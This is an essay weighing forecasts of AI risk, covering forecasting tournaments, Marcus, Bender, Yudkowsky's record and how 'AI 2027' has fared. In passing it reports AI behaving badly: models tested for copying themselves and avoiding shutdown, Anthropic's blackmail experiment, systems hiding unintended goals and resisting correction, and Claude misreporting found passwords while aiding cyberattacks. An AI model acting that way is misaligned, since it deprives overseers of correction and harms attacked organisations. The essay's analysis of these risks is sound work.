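The difference between the groups may have little to do with accuracy. With only two groups, any two things that differ between them will appear related. The experts expected more from AI and feared it more, but they were also far more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup, and may have picked up both views from that community. Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests that some of them were more pessimistic in general.

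These correlations could also miss transfer. Nobody knows which participants are accurate about 2100, so the institute could only check whether people who were accurate about the near future lean toward a particular view. Suppose the best estimate of extinction risk is 1%, good judges mostly say between 0.5% and 2%, and poor judges say anything from 0.01% to 50%. Transfer would then be strong, but the correlation between accuracy and worry could still be zero, because the poor judges would be wrong in both directions. A better test would be whether the accurate participants agree with each other more than the inaccurate ones do.

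If accuracy about near-term AI carried over strongly to judgments of long-run risk, though, and the truth lay near one end of the range, the more accurate forecasters should have leaned toward that end. There is no evidence in the tournament results that they did, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

Skeptics about risk can cite one result, which is that the participants best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the danger. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of experts put it at 0.24%. But that group of experts had only five people. The superforecasters also scored well mainly by predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small community who talk to each other a lot, and that is a different skill from predicting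 what will happen by 2100.

A reader of the announcement countered that several forecasters with outstanding recent records, including a team called Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. The reader warned that the sample was small and that confirmation bias might explain why the pattern stood out.

### Would they agree if they knew the arguments better?

Alexander suggested that many participants in the tournament had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that was partly a test of this idea. It was an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

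The participants were 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" people, who were AI safety researchers and others who knew a lot about AI. They debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views.

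The median skeptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%. A large gap was expected because the researchers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, but it shrank very little, even though both groups could describe the other side's arguments well by the end. Lack of exposure to those arguments therefore can't be the main reason these skeptics weren't worried.

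Field's survey seems to suggest the opposite, since the least worried respondents knew least about safety concepts, but the connection was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreeing that people overstate the catastrophic risks, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was clearer on a narrower question, whether we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can, compared with 41% of the others.

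The survey also included a small experiment. Field gave each respondent one of four short passages, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news story about AI, and then repeated the questions. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but too little for Field to conclude that the passages had made a difference. Respondents spent less than five minutes reading, and only 87 got past this stage, so the experiment couldn't have detected a modest effect. Together with the 80 hours that the skeptics put in, though, the result suggests that ignorance is a poor explanation for most of the disagreement.

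### What would change their minds?

After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. They defined this as AI that could cheaply replace human labour, or that changed the economy just as profoundly. The median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts, only about 20 of whom replied.

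The superforecasters were therefore less worried partly because of how capable they expected AI to become. But when both groups assumed the same powerful technology, the experts' risk estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times without that assumption, so most of the disagreement was about what such a technology would do.

The 2023 collaboration gave a similar result. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

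Participants also looked for cruxes, events by 2030 that would change their estimates of the risk. One of the best they found for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Skeptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned would worry less if it didn't. But learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

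Part of the reason is that someone's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person at 25% who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If the event would lower the estimate to 6.2%, its not happening must raise the estimate to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 is 25. A skeptic who starts at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a one in ten chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%.

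The skeptics said that new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways would influence them most. They gave little weight to theory without such examples. Anthropic's blackmail experiment is roughly the kind of evidence they wanted. The concerned group cared more about whether alignment research was succeeding.

Progress in many AI abilities, which is what people usually argue about, was a weak crux for both groups. If the skeptics described their own reasoning accurately, a wrong forecast about what models can do would rarely undermine their case against catastrophe. The concerned group's behaviour also fits this. Although GPT-4 had just come out and impressed nearly everyone, six of the group's 11 members lowered their risk estimates during the project and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take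 the danger seriously.

People aren't always good at predicting what will change their minds, though, and Rosenberg and colleagues asked about each crux separately. Ten surprises in a row might have more effect than the sum of the individual answers suggests. Field's survey also offers some evidence that expectations about capability matter. Asked on a five-point scale whether they agreed that AI that beats humans is too far away to be worth worrying about, academics averaged 3.2 and safety researchers 1.9. The safety researchers were also more inclined to think that existing methods could produce such AI.

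Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to broader worldviews. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. The skeptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Pinker also objects to long chains of assumptions, so he shares at least that attitude with people who have excellent forecasting records. But those records mostly concern events within two years, and expecting little change is likely to work better over two years than over eighty.

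### What forecasters think in 2026

The institute now regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and the general public, about their beliefs on AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The survey's recent results show what the superforecasters believed after they had underestimated AI.

Superforecasters have caught up with experts in how much they expect from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from last summer with answers from this April and May. Panelists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as much as the experts' did. Superforecasters now expect AI to outperform most professionals at desk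 work by 2047, three years earlier than the experts do, and to complete eight-hour programming tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do.

Both groups' forecasts may still be too low. In the same survey, the median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to manage 3.4-hour tasks at that level of reliability, and the median superforecaster said 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model that could manage 3.1-hour tasks.

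Superforecasters are no longer less worried than experts about smaller disasters, either. In the next survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62%. Such an event would be far smaller than a catastrophe, so people can expect one without expecting AI to threaten humanity.

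The median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100 at 2% if AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030. The estimate was 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. The institute's summary doesn't give the superforecasters' estimates for such a catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether their fear rose along with their expectations.

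That large effect is compatible with the finding that progress was a weak crux, because a very small number multiplied by five is still small. If the median skeptic of 2023 also raised their estimate fivefold, it would go from 0.12% to 0.6%, still far below the concerned group's 20%. An expert who expected slow progress and got rapid progress should revise upward by a lot, but this wouldn't bring the two sides into agreement.

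The estimates also depend heavily on who counts as an expert. In 2022 the median AI expert in the tournament gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe on this scale, without assuming any particular rate of progress. The 2026 panel's experts gave a lower chance even assuming rapid progress. AI improved enormously in between, so the lower estimate probably reflects the choice of experts more than any new reason for optimism.

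### Do these results apply to cognitive scientists?

None of these studies sampled cognitive scientists as a group. Like the skeptics, the superforecasters underestimated AI and saw little danger. But superforecasters tend to start from how often things have happened before, while Pinker and Marcus argued from theories about what minds need, such as a world model. A superforecaster who is surprised by AI can simply expect more from it next time, as many have done, whereas someone whose forecast came from a theory has to decide what was wrong with the theory.

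Superforecasters also give numerical forecasts and are scored on them, while most cognitive scientists have never had to do either. Skill may vary much more among famous essayists than among people in a forecasting tournament. If so, we could learn more from an essayist's past errors than from a tournament participant's. The tournament's null result is therefore weaker evidence about Pinker or Marcus than about another superforecaster.

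A critic who claims that transfer is strong still bears the burden of proof. The evidence is compatible with weak transfer or none. Nobody has yet shown strong transfer, and the reasons people gave in 2023 offer little support for it.

More answers will come in 2030, when the next batch of tournament questions resolves. One question is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. One side of the 2023 collaboration may turn out to be mostly right about the AI of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute regards it as an open question whether we should then trust that side's view of 2100, and how much. Cognitive scientists could help answer this for their own field by putting probabilities on the same events now.

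## What should be made of skeptics who warn about unreliable systems?

In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, from July 2025, Marcus put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at about 3%. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave the same figure, and the median superforecaster gave about an eighth of it. The comparison is rough, because the tournament's question covered the years to 2100 and Marcus gave no date. Still, his estimate is hard to reconcile with the view that weak machines can't hurt anyone.

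Two months earlier Marcus had considered extinction vanishingly unlikely. He changed his mind because of Elon Musk, not because AI had become much smarter. Musk had introduced a new version of Grok, his company's chatbot, by saying that AI would probably be good for humanity and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Musk's engineers were struggling to stop Grok from producing antisemitic abuse. Marcus imagined someone that reckless, with political influence, military contracts and perhaps one day billions of robots, releasing an AI that needn't be very clever but that nobody could properly control.

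Most of this estimate concerns people, so correcting Marcus's view of language models wouldn't change it much. But one reason he went no higher was that Grok was "hardly smart enough to map out an effective world domination", and that reason has weakened as models have improved.

### Mediocre AI

Marcus had made the general argument in March 2023, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. He still thought language models had little to do with human-level AI, but he was worried anyway. He called the near-term danger "MAI risk", for mediocre AI, meaning unreliable software that huge numbers of people use and that can act in the world. He thought power matters more than intelligence, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He also thought a program gets power mostly through access, and one company had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software.

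Marcus also worried about what criminals and terrorists would do with language models. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had just warned that the models would help people commit fraud and spread propaganda. Marcus thought terrorists might even use them to start a nuclear war or release a pathogen worse than covid-19. He said that nobody knew how likely this was, but that the chance wasn't zero.

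In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus writes that he and Hinton are both deeply worried, even though Hinton thinks neural networks understand the world and he thinks they don't. That spring Marcus signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, with more than 1,000 others, and in May he testified to the US Senate. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that he didn't sign a shorter statement about reducing "the risk of extinction". He told Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, that extinction didn't worry him much for now because the scenarios weren't concrete enough.

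Some of Marcus's fears come from his low opinion of the models. A program that invents facts is more dangerous in a hospital than one that gets them right, so if he underestimated how good the models would become, he should be less afraid of their use in hospitals. The same doesn't apply to his fear of terrorists using them, because a terrorist benefits from a program that works.

By the autumn of 2026, Marcus was warning about both. In September, on the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, he argued in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that self-regulation was insufficient. Six days later, Moriarty reported that Marcus expected AI to cost lives and thought that letting companies police themselves left infrastructure vulnerable. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), Marcus listed harms he thinks have already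 happened, including fake pornography of real people, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacks that some people call "Black October". He thinks it is easy to argue that the technology has been bad for society overall. He also concedes that it has affected jobs less than some people expected and that friends of his get a lot out of it, mainly for programming.

### Why Marcus rejects extinction by 2030

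Marcus wrote his September 2026 essay about extinction in response to Coxon's claim that humans might not be here in five years. He gave several reasons for doubting the claim, some of which depend more on the limits of AI than others do.

Marcus doesn't think machines are trying to take over the world, now or anytime soon. This is a claim about today's systems, so new evidence could overturn it quickly. When people spoke of "rogue AI", Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?*, called it "really just bad software". He may be right that those systems had no ambitions. But a program that ignores its operators can do the same damage whether or not anyone would say it wants something, and more capable programs can do more damage.

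He also thinks people underestimate how hard it would be to wipe out humanity. We are genetically diverse, live almost everywhere and are very resourceful, so even a terrible plague would probably leave survivors. This is a good argument against extinction from a single disaster, however capable the AI that helped to cause it. It is less convincing against a hostile superintelligence, which, unlike a virus, could search for survivors. It also does little to rule out a catastrophe that kills billions of people without ending the species.

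Marcus's last objection is that nobody has explained how a superintelligent machine with a motive would kill everyone. The best attempt he has seen is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he finds its explanation weak. Those who disagree often reply that a beginner can be sure a chess grandmaster will beat them without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. But chess players start with equal forces and the better one nearly always wins, whereas in war the cleverer side can lose for lack of soldiers, fuel or factories. The lack of a detailed explanation should therefore lower our confidence that AI would win, though it doesn't show that humans would.

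Someone can reject extinction by 2030 and still think there is a 3% chance of it at some point, or a much higher one. Marcus's advice on the Yudkowsky and Soares book, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." According to a passage Marshall quotes in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would soon do but found Coxon's account of attitudes inside the companies plausible and disconcerting.

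According to a note at the end of *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus wants society to work much harder on AI safety, because even 10 or 20 years isn't a lot of time. If he has underestimated the pace of progress, his advice becomes more urgent.

### Bender on the people behind the machines

Bender doubts the models' abilities more thoroughly than Marcus, and her account of harm begins with that doubt. People understand language by imagining what the writer was trying to say. When a program produces fluent text, they do the same out of habit and imagine a mind that isn't there. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that turned users' statements into questions, as some therapists do. He expected anyone who saw its rules to realise it understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

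Bender says companies profit from this illusion by selling programs as nearly finished replacements for skilled people. Some products are meant for a task that nobody could do, such as recognising criminals from photographs of their faces. Others are badly built or break down when ordinary people use them. Sellers make these problems worse when they exaggerate what a product can do.

Institutions can then use the programs to avoid responsibility. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would be a cabinet minister and decide who won public contracts. The government said this would prevent corruption. Bender replies that such decisions almost certainly need judgment, and that the people Albanians elected to exercise it were shirking their duty.

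This objection holds even if Bender has badly underestimated the models. Suppose Diella's successors choose contractors better than any minister could. The public would get better roads for its money, but voters would still have nobody to dismiss when a decision went badly, and officials would have a better excuse for handing over the next decision.

The same is true of several of her other complaints. She says facial recognition can be a matter of life and death both when it fails and when it works, since a government can arrest the wrong person by mistake or track down the right one for a bad reason. Better systems would make mistaken arrests less common but make it easier to track people down. Her objections to low pay for the workers who label training data and to the growing power of a few companies don't depend on the models being bad either.

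Her account is much less useful for judging dangers that come from real ability. Someone who thinks the models' reasoning is an illusion has little reason to ask what would happen if one could design a virus. She recommends severe testing before anyone uses such systems, but testing a medical chatbot for wrong answers wouldn't reveal that it also gives accurate advice to someone planning a poisoning.

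### Which dangers grow as models improve?

Unreliable systems mostly hurt the people who depend on them. Competent ones can also hurt people whom someone else wants to harm.

A more capable model makes up less advice, but people may also check it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a chatbot's medical answers are wrong and users catch 80% of the errors. They then act on 10 wrong answers in every 1,000. If a better model is wrong only 0.5% of the time, but users trust it more and catch just 10% of its errors, they act on 4.5 in every 1,000. But if they also ask three times as many questions, the total rises from 10 to 13.5. A caption in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) makes a related point, that exaggerating AI's abilities makes people who don't know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes.

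Critical infrastructure has the same problem on a larger scale. Better models write code with fewer faults, so companies let them write more of it and employ fewer people who could repair it. If many companies use the same model, they may also share the same fault. *Slopworld 2035*, a story and analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an extreme version of this worry, in which AI that is dumber than people could destroy humanity through hype and overconfidence. Such a catastrophe is less likely if the skeptics are wrong, because it depends on people giving power to systems that aren't good enough to use it.

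Unreliability is much less of a problem for an attacker, who can try again, than for a patient who acts on a model's first answer. If a program succeeds in breaking into a computer 30% of the time, ten independent attempts give it a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. So a skeptic can be right that a model fails most of the time and still underestimate the danger from it. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, and may eventually gain the advantage, but many organisations are slow to install the fixes.

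Biological weapons are different because each attempt takes time, materials and skill. An invented step in the instructions could ruin months of work, and an amateur might not know which step was wrong. The models' unreliability therefore protects us, and a reader who learns that they are more accurate than Marcus thought should worry more. Marcus thinks people would eventually stop a biological attack before it came close to killing everyone. That judgment depends as much on medicine and government as on AI, so we can infer little about it from his mistakes about language models.

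Loss of control could become more or less likely as models improve. Some failures happen because an agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, misunderstands what its operators want or has badly written safeguards. Those failures should become rarer. But if a system has picked up a goal that its developers didn't intend, being more capable makes it better at hiding that goal and resisting correction.

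| Danger | If models are more capable than the skeptic thought |
|---|---|
| Fabricated advice | Smaller for each answer, but possibly larger in total if people check less |
| Failure in critical infrastructure | Fewer faults, but more dependence on the same systems |
| Surveillance and concentrated power | Larger |
| Cyberattack | Larger, at least until defenders catch up |
| Biological weapons | Larger |
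| Agents that misunderstand their orders | Smaller |
| Systems that pursue unintended goals | Larger |

Because Marcus underestimated language models, most of the dangers that could kill millions are greater than he thought, while the dangers he overestimated are mostly everyday ones. Readers should therefore take some of his warnings about catastrophe more seriously than before. They should also raise his 3% estimate somewhat, to the extent that he kept it low because he thought the machines were stupid.

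### What has happened since the warnings

In an interview with Calcalist in May 2023, Marcus predicted that false medical information from AI would lead people to take the wrong medicine or even die. He expected more cybercrime, and he thought that programs writing code without understanding security would leave many systems open to attack.

The first of these has happened, at least in its milder form. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. The doctors couldn't see his conversation, but when they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, it also suggested bromide, without a specific health warning.

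We can't tell from one case how common this is, or how many people got good advice from the same program. The prediction was also easy, because with hundreds of millions of people asking chatbots about their health, someone was almost bound to come to harm. Marcus therefore gets only a little credit for it. His October 2026 warning that AI will lead to deaths is similar. We can't learn much from such a forecast unless he says how many deaths he expects, and by when.

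Marcus's warning about cybercrime was more informative. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that turned out not to work, which is the kind of fault Marcus complains about. Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks, but the group still broke into a few of the organisations.

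The hacks of October 2026 were more serious. Near the end of the month, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that security researchers trying to expose weaknesses had carried out most of the important ones so far, and that this wouldn't last. He thought the scariest was a break-in at Anthropic's Slack, which its staff use for messaging. Cathedral, the startup responsible, said its AI agents got into Anthropic's systems in less than 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

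Marcus deserves credit for expecting computer crime to increase, but it increased partly because the models became good at programming, which he was slow to expect. Someone can evidently be better at judging the harm from a technology than at judging the technology itself. This is only one example, but it fits the tournament's results, which showed no strong connection between the two skills.

His warning about faulty code is harder to check. After a massive outage at Microsoft in November 2026, Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, wrote that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code turned out to be responsible. That was a guess, and it shouldn't count as a successful prediction unless an investigation confirms it. Large outages happened before programs could write code, and one of the worst, in July 2024, came from a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software.

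### Do these skeptics lull the public?

The Intrinsic Perspective's *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* (2022) argues that critics, including Marcus by name, keep calling AI unintelligent as its abilities grow because it doesn't think as a human does. The essay says this leads the public to take the technology less seriously than it should, while companies carry on building it. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

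Marcus has called for legal liability, audits and international treaties, so it is odd to accuse him of discouraging regulation. But people may remember only part of a message. Someone who hears that the models are parlour tricks may reasonably conclude that no treaty is needed, even if the speaker wants one. Marshall noticed something like this after Coxon's warning, when many left-leaning critics of AI said the industry was just trying to scare people. Marshall shares much of their distrust but thinks they reached that conclusion too easily.

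The skeptics make a similar charge in return, that talk of extinction helps the companies. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) points out that a warning of extinction can also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out the harms of data centres and AI weapons, while executives get very rich. Bender and Hanna likewise treat doom as a form of hype in *The AI Con*. Marcus thinks that a decade of such talk has mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful, and that investors add billions each time someone says AI will kill us all.

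This may be true of some investors, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for it in the investment figures. In her 2026 chapter, Bender herself attributes much of the money, including a record $150.79 billion of private investment in 2024, to how convincingly chatbots imitate people.

Marcus also helped to spread the message he now blames. His September 2026 essay lists the pause letter, which he signed, among the doomers' publicity successes. In March 2023 he wrote that criticising people for focusing on the wrong risks "isn't helping anybody". He could fairly say that he learned from what happened next, since the companies grew much richer and the pause never came. But they might have grown just as fast without the letter.

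The claim about distraction is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more throughout. However, the exposures were brief, and parliaments have limited time for debate, so it is harder for them to address both risks than for individuals to worry about both.

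## Would the same test lower the weight given to people who fear catastrophe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to spread the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, and Yudkowsky has a record of failed forecasts too. After he began saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed that record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), much as Alexander later reviewed Pinker's.

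Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk any more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and he thought AI might deserve more attention than any other existential risk. He put the chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe this century at a few per cent. He didn't argue for trusting Yudkowsky less than other thoughtful people. Treating Pinker the same way would mean giving his opinion of AI risk no extra weight for his fame as a psychologist, but no less weight than theirs.

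### What Yudkowsky got wrong

Garfinkel gives six examples and treats two of them as fairly clear misses. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology, which would let people build machines atom by atom, would arrive by 2010. He thought someone would almost certainly misuse it, and he hoped that superintelligent AI would come first and save us. In 2001 he expected that the AI his small institute was planning would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, though he called this only a guess that depended on funding.

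The third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", a program that a small team with a few deep insights would make clever enough to rewrite itself. It would soon take over the world without much computing power. Hanson thought computing power and data mattered more, and both have been central to AI's progress since. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by typing in facts, which now looks like a dead end.

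The other examples are more debatable. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when Garfinkel thinks the arguments still had crucial gaps. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky relied too heavily on theorems about consistent choice to predict how advanced AI would behave. Finally, Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

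Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is more relevant to catastrophic risk than anything Pinker said about GPT-4, because it predicted a catastrophe. But it combined two claims, that the technology would arrive by 2010 and that people would destroy themselves with it. The technology never arrived, so the first claim was wrong and the second remains untested.

Yudkowsky's picture of a program in a basement may be a failed premise. Garfinkel says that the classic arguments for AI risk often began with the claim that one project would leap ahead too suddenly for anyone to respond. If powerful AI needs huge data centres, governments can see it coming and rival companies may be close behind. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that it hardly matters whether AI takes a week or four years to go far beyond human intelligence. That reply seems hasty, since people could do a lot of testing and lawmaking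 in four years. Yudkowsky was still right that AI would help to improve AI, though this is happening in companies with enormous data centres.

### What his defenders replied

Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said that a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would eventually want to correct something in the post. In a comment after the discussion, he explained that he had been reading old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had formed the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He picked the examples that came to mind, then realised he couldn't defend them as representative.

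Quotations from Marcus raise the same problem. Garfinkel said he chose only Yudkowsky's failures because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes and many readers already admired him, so they knew about those. That is a fair reason to publish the failures, but readers still have to combine the two themselves.

Some commenters objected that the clearest failed forecasts were too old to count. One compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay, and Yudkowsky disowns on his website everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. Garfinkel rejected the comparison because few 20-year-olds decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. Old forecasts are also the ones that can now be checked against what happened.

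Yudkowsky has written about why his early plans ignored the difficulty of making AI safe, but Garfinkel couldn't find him drawing a lesson from having expected doom too soon. Another reader pointed to a dialogue in which Yudkowsky discusses the forecasts of "a certain teenaged futurist" and says that hardly anyone in 1999 put probabilities on such things. That offers some explanation, but it is less reassuring because his later forecasts were also extreme.

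The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. Ngo argued that for people who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people with clean records have never made a big claim. Yudkowsky had recognised early that AI would matter, and many people concerned with existential risk had since moved toward his views. Ngo considered this much better evidence than a list of old mistakes.

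Garfinkel answered that being unusually original doesn't necessarily make someone's probability estimates more trustworthy. The first person to take seriously the theory that covid-19 escaped from a laboratory may not be the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers can become attached to their ideas, and some may be early because they are more confident than the evidence allows. Garfinkel would still defer somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal. But he noted that people who resisted an idea and later accepted it have at least shown some open-mindedness, which is a point in Hofstadter's favour.

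Ngo's allowance for pioneers would also have to apply to Marcus, who has made claims about the limits of neural networks since 2001. A psychologist who never wrote about AI has no track record of forecasts about it.

Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but he would still give Yudkowsky's view a lot of weight after correcting for that. In Ngo's example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10%. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and give it about 30% of the weight, so the average is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%. That is about double the 10% a reader would get by ignoring Yudkowsky. Ngo thought a twofold difference would seldom change which research deserves money.

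Another commenter replied that the exact probability of AI killing everyone can matter enormously to someone choosing between work on AI risk and work on pandemics. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, then preventing a pandemic that would have wiped us out saves humanity in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it saves humanity in half of all cases.

Garfinkel later conceded that his post did little to support its main conclusion. The post listed Yudkowsky's errors without weighing them against the time he had spent on the subject and the arguments he had invented. Garfinkel said he should have defended that conclusion properly or offered the examples only as some evidence about reliability, and he considered dropping the example about theorems. He still held that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions.

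### How "AI 2027" has done so far

Pinker also uses a forecast against people who fear AI. His November essay begins with the ending of "AI 2027", the scenario that Alexander helped write and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Pinker says that Alexander has given no date for extinction, but that the authors' most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now". He adds that their medians were "somewhat longer".

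In the passage Pinker quotes, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, though readers could easily conclude that Alexander's group set this in 2027. The group chose 2027 as the year in which AI takes over the work of improving itself and becomes superintelligent.

The year a forecaster considers most likely can still have a low probability. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and no other year more than 15%, 2027 is the mode, but the forecaster still sees an 80% chance that the event happens in another year or never. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives two of its authors' median dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which they take to mean AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. Some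 of the early figures are rough reconstructions.

| When they made the forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Not recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when "AI 2027" came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median forecast of 2027 when the group started drafting, and moved it to 2028 two months before publication. The project says it was never confident of 2027. It complains that several newspapers invented or exaggerated a change of mind, partly by comparing its old mode with its new medians, but admits it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Readers were also likely to remember 2027 because it was in the title.

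Lifland and Kokotajlo have also checked their own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on a programming test by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than they had predicted. They published every numerical prediction with its outcome, so critics can check the grades.

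By October 2026, Todd was reporting that events had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which made the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts in his comparison. Its revenue forecast was too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual rate that month was about $65 billion.

Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on his 2021 forecast of how AI would develop over the next five years. Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog, says Kokotajlo got it all right, but then lists three exceptions. Two were events he expected too late. He forecast that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated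 propaganda that hadn't happened.

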